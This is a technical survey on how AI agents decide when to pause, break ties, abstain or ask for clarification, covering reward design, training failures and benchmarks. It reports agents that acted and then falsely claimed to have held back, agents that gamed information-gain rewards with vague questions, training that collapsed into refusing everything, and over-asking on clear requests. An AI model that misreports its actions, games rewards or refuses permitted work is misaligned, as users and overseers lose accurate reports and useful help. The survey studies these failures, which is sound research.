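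Continuity may not be essential for circuits, since James Anderson and Mohamed Gouda showed in 1991 that computer circuits can hesitate in this way without it. No experiment could prove that a decision would take forever, but engineers can provoke long delays. Lamport reports that a test circuit can search for awkward inputs that make a device hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond. We can't tell from the principle how often such delays happen by accident, because it is consistent with a rate of one in a thousand decisions or one in a trillion.

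If the principle also covers people, nobody can be certain of deciding in time, however careful they are. Someone who fails to act because a decision took unusually long may therefore have an excuse, even if the result was bad. Someone who believes she should act but still hasn't may be stuck rather than weak-willed. The designer of a software agent has less of an excuse, because the designer sets how long the agent has and what happens while it decides.

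### Rules for breaking a tie

A shopper can take one of two identical soup cans without following any rule. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes this from tossing a coin, acting on a hunch and giving in to a brute desire. A program needs some procedure for taking one, even if it is only "use the first item in the list", so its designer should choose that procedure deliberately.

| Rule | Safe when | Main risk |
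|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | Nothing the agent can learn separates the options | A second draw reverses the first |
| Follow a fixed order | People need to predict or check the choice | The order favours one option for a bad reason |
| Keep the current plan | Changing would waste work | The agent ignores new evidence |
| Take the most reversible option | Undoing it really works | The reversible option doesn't do the job |
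| Abstain | Leaving things alone does little harm | The problem gets worse while nobody acts |

Whether to use a random draw or a fixed order often depends on what other agents are doing. If a thousand agents each have to pick one of two identical servers, alphabetical order sends them all to the same one and may overload it, while random picks send about 500 to each. A fixed rule works better for two people walking towards each other in a corridor, because they never block each other if both always keep to the right, but do so half the time if each picks a side at random.

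An agent that picks at random should use a random-number generator, because the language model itself may favour some options. GPT-3.5, for example, favoured the letters D and E in the KnowNo experiments. The agent should also record the result so that it doesn't draw again when it returns to the problem. Fixed orders can also have a hidden bias. For example, always choosing the first supplier alphabetically favours suppliers with names early in the alphabet, which gives the others a reason to change their names.

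These rules are for options that are still tied, or whose difference is smaller than the error in the estimates. Suppose the agent estimates that deleting one backup folder is worth 52 and deleting the other is worth 48. If it trusts those estimates and can't ask anyone, it should choose the option worth 52, because a random pick would average 50. It also shouldn't give up more than the gap between the options for other advantages, such as being able to undo the action.

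A reasonable default is for the agent to do nothing if that scores higher than every option. Otherwise, it continues any plan already under way. If it hasn't started one, it takes the option that is easiest to undo, and chooses at random or by a fixed order only if the options are equally easy to undo.

### Switching and averaging

Switching between two equally good plans, or mixing them, can be worse than following either one. Suppose an agent has to rename a field that appears in 40 files of a program, and `client_id` and `customer_id` are equally good names. Either name takes 40 edits. If the agent uses `client_id` in 20 files and then changes its mind, it has to redo those 20 and edit the other 20, for a total of 60 edits. If it uses each name in half of the files, the program stops working.

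An agent that re-estimates the two names after every edit and switches to whichever is ahead might never finish. It should switch only when the other name's advantage is worth more than the extra work. After 10 edits, keeping the current name takes 30 more and switching takes 40, so the other name would have to be better by enough to justify 10 extra edits. This reasoning avoids the fallacy of honouring past effort because it compares only the work left under each plan.

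Salamon (2016), in *The correct response to uncertainty is not half-speed*, describes people doing much the same thing. She was driving to a hotel on a long road without branches and began to worry she had passed it. She drove on for several minutes at 30 miles per hour instead of turning round or continuing at 60.

Suppose the hotel was equally likely to be 5 miles ahead or 5 miles behind, and she would turn round after 5 miles if she hadn't found it.

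| | Hotel ahead | Hotel behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on at 60 mph | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Turn round at 60 mph | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Carry on at 30 mph, then turn round at 60 mph if necessary | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |

Driving ahead at 30 is 5 minutes worse than driving ahead at 60 wherever the hotel is. Her other examples include half-writing a document while wondering whether to hand the job to someone else, and novices at parkour, a sport of running and jumping over obstacles, who abort a jump too late to stop safely. This is apparently more dangerous than either making the jump or staying put. For the document, she suggests taking a minute to think and then writing at full speed, handing it over, or writing at full speed for a set time before reviewing the decision.

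Several commenters defended slowing down because a driver at 30 is more likely to spot a sign or a landmark. That is a fair defence if she would otherwise miss the hotel, but then driving slowly is a way of gathering information, and she should compare it with stopping to look at a map. The same defence doesn't apply to half-writing a document, because doing so reveals little about who should write it.

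Another reader pointed out that averaging is wrong only for some goals. Standing halfway between two possible hotels is useless. But suppose an ambulance is equally likely to get a call from either of two towns 10 miles apart, and the harm from delay grows with the square of the distance. Waiting in one of the towns gives an average harm of (0 + 100)/2 = 50, while waiting halfway gives 5² = 25. Lamport similarly suggests that people who can't decide between chocolate and vanilla ice cream have half of each. An agent should evaluate a mixture of its options as a separate candidate, because a compromise between two good plans isn't always good.

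For plans that don't mix, the same discussion mentions posterior sampling. The agent picks one possible state of the world at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each state is, and follows the best plan for that state. With a 50/50 belief, Salamon would in effect toss a coin and then drive at 60 in one direction until she learned something.

### Ties between options that resist comparison

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser use "picking" to mean selecting among options when a person is indifferent between them. Sunstein thinks picking has big advantages because it is easier and simpler, and that government officials should sometimes do it. Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. Justifying a choice requires a reason to take one option over the other, whereas justifying a pick requires only a reason to take one or the other and no reason to prefer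 either.

Picking is harder to defend when the options are hard to compare rather than equal, like the careers in law and music described earlier. The whipped cream test can reveal such cases, because if clearly improving one option doesn't make it better than the other, the two weren't equal.

Another of Chang's examples in *Hard Choices* is a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. She may find neither more painful overall. If a new treatment shortened the headache by a week, she might still find neither more painful, which would mean the two weren't equal to begin with. This test only works if the improvement is large enough for her to notice. Otherwise, the result reflects only the limits of her judgment. For a software agent whose value estimates can be off by 5 points either way, a 1-point bonus is too small for the test.

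More facts may not help the patient. She may already know how each pain feels and how long it lasts, and she is the authority on which is worse for her. Chang extends this to choices where people can be mistaken. People don't need to be absolutely certain that the kitchen light is off before going to work, only certain enough for what is at stake. Chang argues that a person can likewise be certain enough that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, even though some facts are missing. Further research is then over-asking, because no likely finding would make one option better.

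The test doesn't rule out the possibility that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", with no definite answer in borderline cases. Chang accepts this in a chapter for a collection on incommensurability, and relies on separate arguments to exclude vagueness. She also argues in *Hard Choices* that if vagueness fully explained these cases, people could settle them arbitrarily, which doesn't fit how hard they find them. That argument is suggestive at most, since people also agonise over trivial choices.

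In Chang's account, how a person can choose depends on how the options relate. If they are equal, a rational person picks one. If they can't be compared, a person can only "plump" for one, which Chang counts as arbitrary and outside the scope of reason. Chang thinks hard choices are usually between options on a par, where the difference is real but favours neither option. In those cases, a person can commit to one option and so create a reason to pursue it. An agent working for a user can't make that commitment on the user's behalf, but it can explain how the options differ and leave the choice open.

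An agent that treats incomparable options as ordinary ties can also end up worse off by switching between them. Suppose it has reserved a flat with a balcony in one city. A flat in another city seems neither better nor worse, so the agent sees no reason not to swap. Later it swaps again, for a flat in the first city that is identical to the original but has no balcony, because this too seems neither better nor worse than the one it holds. The agent has now lost a balcony and gained nothing. To avoid this, it can keep a list of the options it has given up and refuse anything worse than one of them.

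An agent can find out whether a user is indifferent or conflicted by allowing answers other than picking one option. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities that can disagree. Indifference means that no priority favours either option, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Conflict means that strong priorities disagree, as when choosing whether it hits one's mother or 1,000 strangers. If a survey forces a choice, both states look like a preference for the chosen option.

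In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that forcing answers caused large errors on some measures of what a program learned about a person's preferences and modest errors on others. Letting simulated people report indecision substantially reduced the number of questions needed, even when the report didn't separate conflict from indifference. Real people might report their indecision less reliably. Still, an agent can offer both "I don't mind" and "I can't decide" as answers with almost no effort, and the two call for different responses, since the agent can pick after "I don't mind".

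### Abstaining when an agent's parts disagree

Some agents combine the judgments of several models or modules, and these judgments can conflict much as a person's priorities do. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) suggests comparing the modules' reasoning as well as their conclusions. If they describe the case in similar terms but recommend different actions, the disagreement is more likely to be about how to weigh values than about the facts, so it may not be an error. If they describe the case differently, checking a fact might settle the disagreement. This comparison is only suggestive, because two runs of the same model can give the same reasons and still choose different options by chance.

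Tanwisuth (2025), in *Well-Founded Arbitration Under Internal Epistemic Pluralities*, proposes that an agent should abstain until such conflicts no longer affect its behaviour. The proposal is a draft that its author describes as work in progress, written without an institutional affiliation, and it reports no experiments. In it, several internal "experts" score every action from 0 to 1. The agent combines the scores and turns them into probabilities of taking each action. It may act only if it passes two tests:

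- Sufficiency: when the agent summarises the experts' scores, it doesn't lump together sets of scores that would lead it to behave differently.
- Stability: every reasonable way of weighting the experts gives nearly the same probabilities.

Under the second test, the agent can pick between two actions if every expert gives them the same score, because the weighting of the experts then makes no difference. If one expert strongly favours the first action and another the second, the probabilities depend on which expert the agent trusts more, so it abstains.

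The draft's worked example is less convincing because its arithmetic is wrong. Three experts all give the first action a score of 1. Two of them give the other actions 0, and one gives the second action 0.1. According to the draft, this small disagreement fails both tests, so the agent must abstain. But by the draft's own formula, the agent takes the first action with a probability of 98.7% if it trusts only the first expert and 98.2% if it trusts only the dissenter. The measured differences are about 0.001 for stability and 0.0001 for sufficiency, well below the draft's limit of 0.01, so the agent would act.

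Correcting the figures fixes the example, but the principle behind it is still wrong. All three experts rank the same action first, so no way of weighting them would change the best choice, and the agent could gain nothing by abstaining to resolve their disagreement. The tests measure how much the probabilities change, but the value of abstaining depends on whether a different action would turn out to be better, and by how much.

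Tanwisuth argues that abstaining preserves the agent's options, which is true only if those options will still be available later. Suppose a disk will fill up at midnight and crash a server. One expert scores deleting old logs at 0.9 and moving a database at 0.6, and another reverses the scores. Both score doing nothing at 0. The two actions tie at an average of 0.75. If the limit in the stability test is strict enough, the agent fails the test and does nothing, which both experts rate worst.

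A designer can fix this by making "abstain" one of the actions that the experts score, with the effects of delay included. In the disk example, the agent would immediately rule out abstaining and then break the tie between the other two actions, perhaps by moving the database, since that can be undone. If the experts disagreed about deleting a user's only copy of some files, and waiting until morning would do no harm, abstaining would probably score highest and the agent could leave the question for the user.

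## Training a policy to pause

An agent can learn when to pause through reinforcement learning if pausing is one of its actions and has its own reward. The size of that reward largely determines how often the trained agent pauses.

### The reward for abstaining

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for succeeding at a task, 0 for failing and r for abstaining. If its chance of succeeding is q, its expected reward for trying is also q, so the best policy is to abstain when q is below r. This is the reject option with rewards in place of losses. The table shows what the policy does with five tasks on which the agent's chances of success are 95%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 10%.

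| Reward for abstaining, r | Tasks attempted | Average successes | Share of attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.85 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.35 | 78% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 95% |

Raising r, the reward for abstaining, makes the agent more reliable when it acts, but it also gets less done. The designer should set r to what abstaining is worth. If a person takes over, succeeds 70% of the time and spends effort worth 0.1, r should be 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers across several models and datasets.

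A designer can also penalise mistakes. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. If the chance of being right is q, answering has an expected reward of q − (1 − q)λ, which is negative when q is below λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which give thresholds of 50% and 99%. *TIAR* (2026) criticises the common choice of λ = 1 because it sets the same 50% threshold for easy and hard questions. But difficulty already lowers q, so a fixed threshold is fine as long as mistakes are equally bad on all questions.

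*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) deducts α from the reward for each question, so asking increases the expected reward when it raises expected accuracy by more than α. The agent learns from experience whether the value of the information exceeds this penalty, instead of calculating it.

### A bonus over a random guess

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses between two treatments for each patient. It learns from past records of each patient's characteristics, treatment and outcome, with outcomes scored from 0 to 1. The records don't show how a patient would have done on the other treatment. The learner can also abstain, which earns the average outcome of the two treatments (the value of a random guess) plus a small bonus p.

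Suppose p is 0.05 and two treatments have expected outcomes of 0.62 and 0.58 for some kind of patient. The better treatment gives 0.62, while abstaining gives the average of the two plus p, which is 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65, so the learner should abstain. If the expected outcomes were 0.80 and 0.40, abstaining would still give 0.65, but the better treatment would give 0.80. In general, the better treatment beats a random guess by half the difference between the two expected outcomes, so abstaining is best when that difference is less than 2p.

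This bonus rewards near-ties themselves, since the learner earns it even when the treatments are identical and nobody could choose better. It makes sense only if abstaining brings a real benefit, for example because a doctor notices things the records omit. Sawarni and colleagues also justify it as a hedge against outdated records. They prove that guarding against the worst shift in outcomes of up to size α is equivalent to giving random choice a bonus of α/2.

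It is hard to estimate the difference between the treatments for every kind of patient, and their algorithm avoids doing so:

1. The learner splits the records in half.
2. On the first half, it finds the rule with the best estimated outcome in some family, such as small decision trees.
3. It collects the other rules that did nearly as well.
4. It changes each of these so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best rule.
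5. On the second half, it selects the changed rule with the highest value, including bonuses.

The learner abstains where rules that perform almost equally well disagree. These rules tend to disagree where the treatments have similar effects, because choosing the wrong treatment there barely lowers a rule's average outcome.

The main theorem compares the learner with the best rule in the family that never abstains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's value falls short of that rule's by at most a constant times

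(d·log(n/d) + log(1/δ)) / (p·n·κ²)

Here n is the number of records, d measures the complexity of the family of rules, and κ is a lower limit on any patient's chance of getting each treatment. Ten times as many records cut this bound to roughly a tenth. The usual bound for a learner that can't abstain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times as many records cut it only to about a third. The decrease is slower because this learner has to work out which of the nearly tied treatments is better, which takes a lot of data.

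The guarantee includes the bonuses in the learner's value. If the bonuses aren't real and the learner tosses a coin whenever it would have abstained, the bound returns to the slower rate. The theorem also requires the records to include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

A more practical use is to follow doctors' current practice wherever the policy abstains, and to adopt the combined policy only if it beats current practice on separate data. In simulations with at least 1,000 records, this method improved on the existing policy more often than competing methods did. With 500 or fewer records, a learner that never abstained did better.

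### Quitting partway through reasoning

Language models often write long chains of reasoning that end in a wrong answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, add an abstention token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the attempt ends and the model receives a fixed reward r, which represents the value of passing the problem to a person or a stronger model. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

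The value of a partly written answer is the probability that the final answer will be right if the model continues. The rule is to abstain as soon as this value falls below r. If r is 0.3 and the value goes from 0.6 to 0.45 to 0.25, the model abstains at 0.25. Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the values are accurate, this rule earns at least as much reward as never abstaining or deciding whether to abstain based on the question alone.

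The rule can still quit too early because it compares quitting now with never quitting. Suppose the value is 0.28, and the next step will show whether an approach works, which is equally likely to move the value to 0.56 or to 0. Under the rule, the model quits and earns 0.3. If it took the step before deciding, it would earn 0.56 half the time and 0.3 otherwise, or 0.43 on average. The researchers account for this loss in their proof comparing the rule with a check at a fixed later point. Their proof that the rule is optimal assumes that the underlying model already answers as well as any model could.

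The value estimate comes from a probe, a small network that reads the language model's internal activity at each token. The probe was trained on finished attempts, with every token labelled by whether the final answer was right. The training did not change the language model itself, so in effect it produced a trigger for pausing.

The table shows two models' accuracy on the 10% of competition mathematics problems they answered when they abstained on the rest. The middle columns give the best result from three alternative methods.

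| Model | Answers everything | Decides from the question | Decides at token 100 | Decides at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

If Phi-3-mini abstained on 90 of 100 problems, it would get about 6 right instead of 16, so abstaining would be worthwhile only if handing over a problem were worth more than about 0.11 of a correct answer. On grade-school mathematics, where the models started at 87% and 88%, abstaining on 10% of problems raised accuracy on the rest to 92%.

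On average, the models quit in the first half of their reasoning. At a 10% abstention rate, this saved 63% to 86% as many tokens as deciding from the question alone. A probe trained on grade-school problems did almost as well on competition problems as a probe trained on competition problems. Transfer from competition to grade-school problems worked slightly less well, but still beat the alternatives.

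### Rewarding a question by its reply

Questions are harder to reward because their benefit depends on the reply and on what the agent does with it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with a training method called CIGAsk. In a typical task, the model sees a financial table with figures for 2018 and 2019, and a user asks for an amount without naming the year. GPT-4o plays the user and has access to the intended year.

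CIGAsk uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of attempts at the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An attempt can earn three rewards:

- **For the answer:** up to 1, depending on how many words it shares with the correct answer.
- **For the reply:** 0.3 times the increase in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability when the user's reply is included, within set limits. A frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities.
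- **For the decision to ask:** 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, −0.3 for failing to ask about one, −0.3 for asking about a clear one, and 0 for answering a clear one directly.

Suppose the model asks "Which year?" and the reply raises the frozen copy's probability for the correct answer from 20% to 60%. The natural logarithm of that probability rises by 1.10, so the question earns a reward of 0.33. A vague question whose reply adds no new information earns about 0.

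The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,952 questions about financial documents. The answer score measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, answers directly | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| Untrained, always asks | 0.18 | 100% | 100% |
| Untrained, chooses whether to ask | 0.48 | 33% | 41% |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.58 | 0% | 0% |
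| CIGAsk | 0.80 | 87% | 26% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for the reply | 0.74 | 76% | 17% |
| CIGAsk without the reward for the decision | 0.74 | 17% | 4% |

The reward for the decision mainly affected how often the model asked questions, and the reward for the reply mainly made those questions more useful. When the model being trained replaced the frozen copy and scored its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.61.

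Only 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so if the model asks about 26% of the clear ones, about six in ten of its questions would be over-asking. Out of 1,000 requests, it would ask about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. CIGAsk did much better with another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones.

Each result comes from a single training run. Raising the reward for the decision from 0.3 to 0.5 should have increased asking on ambiguous requests, but the rate fell from 87% to 79%, which suggests that runs vary a lot. The method also needs people to label which training requests are ambiguous. These labels don't show whether the ambiguity matters, so a model could learn to ask which of two identical files to delete.

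On two collections of general-knowledge questions that the model hadn't trained on, it asked for clarification on about 6% of the questions in one and 9% in the other, so it hadn't learned to ask about everything. Its direct answers were about as good as before. These results don't show that it would ask when it should on unfamiliar tasks, because the researchers retrained it before testing it on other collections of ambiguous questions.

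### Rewarding requests for help

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that read images ask for help when they can't see enough. For example, when blocks hide an object, the model can ask the user to move them. Across 22 models, average accuracy was 79.8% when the object was clearly visible and more than 60 percentage points lower when the model had to ask for a better view.

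Models that asked more often did not necessarily understand what would help. When the researchers replaced the useful requests on the menu with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch, one model, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, chose a request 49% of the time, up from 37% with the useful ones.

The researchers trained two models with GRPO on roughly 27,000 examples (the figure is from The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*). The examples came from the sketch and cropped-photograph scenarios, two of the benchmark's seven. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer or abstention earned 0, and a valid request for help earned 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on the run. The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-3B did on a video scenario that was not in its training.

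| Reward for a request | Accuracy | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.4% | 18.6 |

With a reward of 0.75, average accuracy on the five unfamiliar scenarios rose from 13% to 35%, compared with 81% when the model got a clear image from the start. The gain was smaller for objects hidden behind blocks, from 0% to 14%, although the model recognised all of them when nothing was in the way.

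Each training example allowed only one response, so the model was rewarded immediately for a valid request and never had to use the new image. The reward for asking therefore works like r for abstaining. At 0.75, asking is better than answering when the chance of a right answer is below 75%. At 1, asking is always at least as good as answering, so the reward gives the model no incentive to stop asking. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral was also trained with a reward of 1, but its average accuracy across all seven scenarios rose from 4.5% to 40.7%, with 3.7 requests per task.

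### How training goes wrong

GRPO learns by comparing attempts, so it can't reinforce asking if no attempt in a group asks. Even when some do, the reward may not change the model's behaviour. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes adding a bonus of 0.1 for steps such as asking for missing information. After 40 more rounds of training, the model neither took such steps nor succeeded more often than one without the bonus. The share of attempts earning the bonus did not rise during training, which was the warning sign.

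More questions might not have helped that agent. When told to ask, it asked five times as often after the user left something out, but its success did not change. Asking every time something was missing recovered only 12% of the missing details' value, compared with 41% for a single request at the right point.

A model can also learn to abstain on every question. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4 points, and the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half.

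| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −1.5 |
| Abstain from everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy half | 0.25 |

If training raises or lowers the model's tendency to answer on all questions at once, heavy losses on the hard questions also push it to abstain on the easy ones. The average reward climbs from −1.5 towards 0, which looks like progress. Once the model almost never answers, training has few answers to learn from and can get stuck.

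In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They tracked 500 questions that the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%, although it still got 94% to 97% right when forced to answer. When they removed the rewards from the hard questions, the collapse didn't happen. A larger model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after about 6,000 steps. A designer can spot the problem by tracking both the model's average reward and how often it answers questions it is known to get right.

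GRPO can also cancel the designer's penalty for wrong answers, because it usually divides scores by their spread within the group. If seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers wrongly, the wrong answer counts the same whether the penalty was 1 or 100. Che and colleagues show that this moves the threshold for answering to 50%. *KARL* (2026) links the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always scores above average. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent the collapse by adjusting the reward for refusing whenever the refusal rate is too high or too low.

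Che and colleagues' solution is to remove abstaining from training. During training, the model always answers and reports its confidence, and the designer applies the threshold only once the model is in use. The model loses the square of the difference between its reported confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This penalty alone would favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% loses 0.21 on average, while one that is deliberately wrong and reports 0% loses nothing. The model must therefore also earn a reward of more than 1 for a right answer. With this method, the small model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it would answer in use rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers read its confidence from its internal activity, so they haven't shown that the method works for confidence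 stated in words.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found another way to avoid a collapse. They gave a model a guaranteed reward for "I don't know" and a different reward for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. No run ended in collapse if answering initially had a higher average reward than "I don't know". When its average reward was sufficiently lower, every run ended with the model answering at most 20% of the problems. In related experiments with logic puzzles, where the safe option was an unproved claim, they first gave a large reward for proper attempts and reduced it once the model had improved. The model then kept making proper attempts, even though the reduced reward had been too low for a model trained on it from the start.

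Rewarding an agent for gaining information can teach it to ask questions that score well without helping the user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a cooperative simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal whenever the agent asked a vague question. The agent soon learned to keep asking whether the user had anything else to add. This earned high rewards in training but failed on tasks that required precise questions. The researchers then trained with a stricter simulated user, and Li and colleagues likewise told theirs to push back on vague questions. A designer can detect the problem by comparing the rewards for specific and generic questions, as *InfoPO* (2026) does.

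An agent can also learn the habits of one simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two agents, one trained with a simulated user whose wording barely varied and the other with a simulated user whose wording varied more. The first agent earned higher rewards in training but got worse at its tasks when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user. The second earned less in training but eventually did better with GPT-4.1. If rewards rise with the training user while results with another user fall, that is a sign that the agent is learning the simulator instead of the task.

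## Testing whether an agent pauses at the right times

An agent can earn high rewards in training and still pause at the wrong times, so its designer should test it on tasks it hasn't seen. The designer has to know in advance which tasks are worth a pause, and count both missed pauses and needless ones. A total count of pauses isn't enough. KnowNo's help rate, for instance, measures how often the robot asked for help but not how often it needed to.

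### Designing the tasks

The easiest way to know whether a task needs a pause is to write two versions of it that differ in one detail. For example, a user asks the agent to delete the old backup, and either two folders fit that description or only one does. The agent should ask when there are two and delete the folder when there is one. Since everything else is identical, a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the extra folder. Agents vary from run to run, so the designer should run each version several times.

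Pairs of this kind test whether an agent notices an ambiguity, but not whether it considers how much the ambiguity matters. To test that, the designer has to vary the gap and the stakes separately. Suppose the agent has a log of which folder the user meant on 100 earlier occasions, so it can estimate how likely each one is. The designer states in the prompt how many points the agent earns for deleting the right folder, and that it earns 0 for deleting the wrong one and loses 2 for asking a question.

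| Chance that the favourite is right | Points for the right deletion | Gap | Value of the answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 100 | 4 | 48 | Ask |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | Delete the favourite |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 10 | Ask |
| 99% | 100 | 98 | 1 | Delete the favourite |
| Identical copies | 100 for either | 0 | 0 | Delete either |

Two of these tasks have a gap of 4, but asking is worthwhile in only one. An agent that asks whenever the gap is below 10 would waste questions on the 5-point task and on the identical copies. It would also fail to ask in the task with a gap of 80, where the answer is worth five times what the agent gives up by asking.

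The tie between the identical copies is harmless. If a test has no harmless ties, an agent that pauses at every tie can score as well as one that pauses only when the answer matters.

Before testing a real agent, the designer can check the tasks with scripted agents. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote cautious, moderate and reckless scripts for each scenario, and kept the scenario only if the reckless script broke more of the scenario's rules than the cautious one. For a test of pausing, the useful scripts are one that never pauses, one that always pauses, and one that pauses at random as often as the agent being tested. Comparing the agent's score with the random script's shows how much the agent gains by pausing on the right tasks.

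### Scoring the pauses

Suppose 40 of 100 tasks need a pause. The agent pauses on 30 of those and on 20 of the other 60, so its pause rate is 75% where it should pause and 33% where it shouldn't. The designer should report both rates, because an agent that always pauses would score 100% on the first.

Net value combines the two by subtracting the harm that pauses cause from the harm they prevent. Suppose each mistake loses the agent 10 points, the agent makes one whenever it fails to pause on a task that needs a pause, and pausing always prevents the mistake.

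| Policy | Pauses | Mistakes | Loss if a pause costs 1 | Loss if a pause costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 50 | 10 | 150 | 350 |
| Always pause | 100 | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Never pause | 0 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Pause on a random half | 50 | 20 | 250 | 450 |
| Pause only where needed | 40 | 0 | 40 | 200 |

The agent scores 250 points more than it would by never pausing if each pause deducts 1 point, and 50 points more if each deducts 5. Always pausing would score even higher with a 1-point deduction, but it is the worst policy in the table with a 5-point deduction. The agent beats both always pausing and never pausing only if the deduction is between 2 and 6 points.

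The agent loses 100 fewer points than random pausing at either pause penalty, because it makes ten fewer mistakes with the same number of pauses. Its pauses are better timed than random ones, but this doesn't establish whether anyone should use the agent. Any single ranking of agents depends on an assumed penalty for pausing, even if the benchmark's creators never state one.

Designers can avoid setting penalties for pauses and mistakes by plotting the agent's failure rate against the number of tasks it attempts. They let the agent attempt only tasks where its confidence is above a threshold, record the share of attempts that fail, and repeat this for other thresholds. In the example, the agent fails on 40% of its attempts if it tries all 100 tasks and on 20% if it tries 50. Random pausing leaves the failure rate at 40% however few tasks the agent attempts, so the curve shows how well the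 agent's confidence predicts failure. Each point on the curve gives a number of pauses and a number of mistakes, and readers can decide how much weight to give each. The accuracy that Davidov and colleagues reported for models answering 10% of the problems is one point on such a curve.

### Tasks that differ in one detail

Liu and colleagues built their benchmark, AgentAbstain, from 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair but not the other, which differs by one change to the request, the environment or the available tools. For example, a user asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy, but in one version of the task the official registry lists the 2025 draft as the approved one.

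An agent passes a pair only if it acts in one version and refuses or asks in the other. Agents that always act or always refuse therefore score 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The 17 models tested passed 46% of the pairs on average. They acted correctly on 81% of the tasks where they should have acted, but abstained on only 59% of those where they should have abstained. On requests with an ambiguous action, the category closest to a near-tie, they passed about 39% of the pairs.

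Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest scores, 59.5% and 59.4%, but they made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini acted correctly 90.5% of the time and held back correctly 65.4% of the time, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus. If acting wrongly does more harm than failing to act, Opus is the better choice.

Agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They held back correctly on 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. In some tasks, the problem came to light only during the work. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to stop on those tasks, they had already seen the problem in a tool's output, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain most of these failures.

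Liu and colleagues checked both what an agent did and what it told the user. In 2.6% of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. A test based only on the final message would have counted those runs as successes. In another 17.8%, the agent took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong.

Each model attempted each task only once, so a pass may have been luck. Half of the tasks call for abstaining, probably a far larger share than in ordinary use, so the overall scores don't predict how often an agent would fail its users. The benchmark also gives a refusal and a question the same credit, even when the question could have led to a finished task.

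### Measuring what a missing fact is worth

AgentAbstain labels tasks "act" or "abstain" without measuring how much the choice matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring it. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses or routing vehicles. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, and an "operator", played by a person or a language model, knows the missing facts.

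Because these are optimisation problems, a program called a solver can calculate the best plan with and without each fact. It scores a plan's loss from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out. The regret of a missing fact h is

regret(h) = min over plans of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true)

The regret is the worst-case loss of the safest plan available to an agent that doesn't know whether h is true. If one plan is best whether or not h is true, the regret is zero and the agent has no reason to ask.

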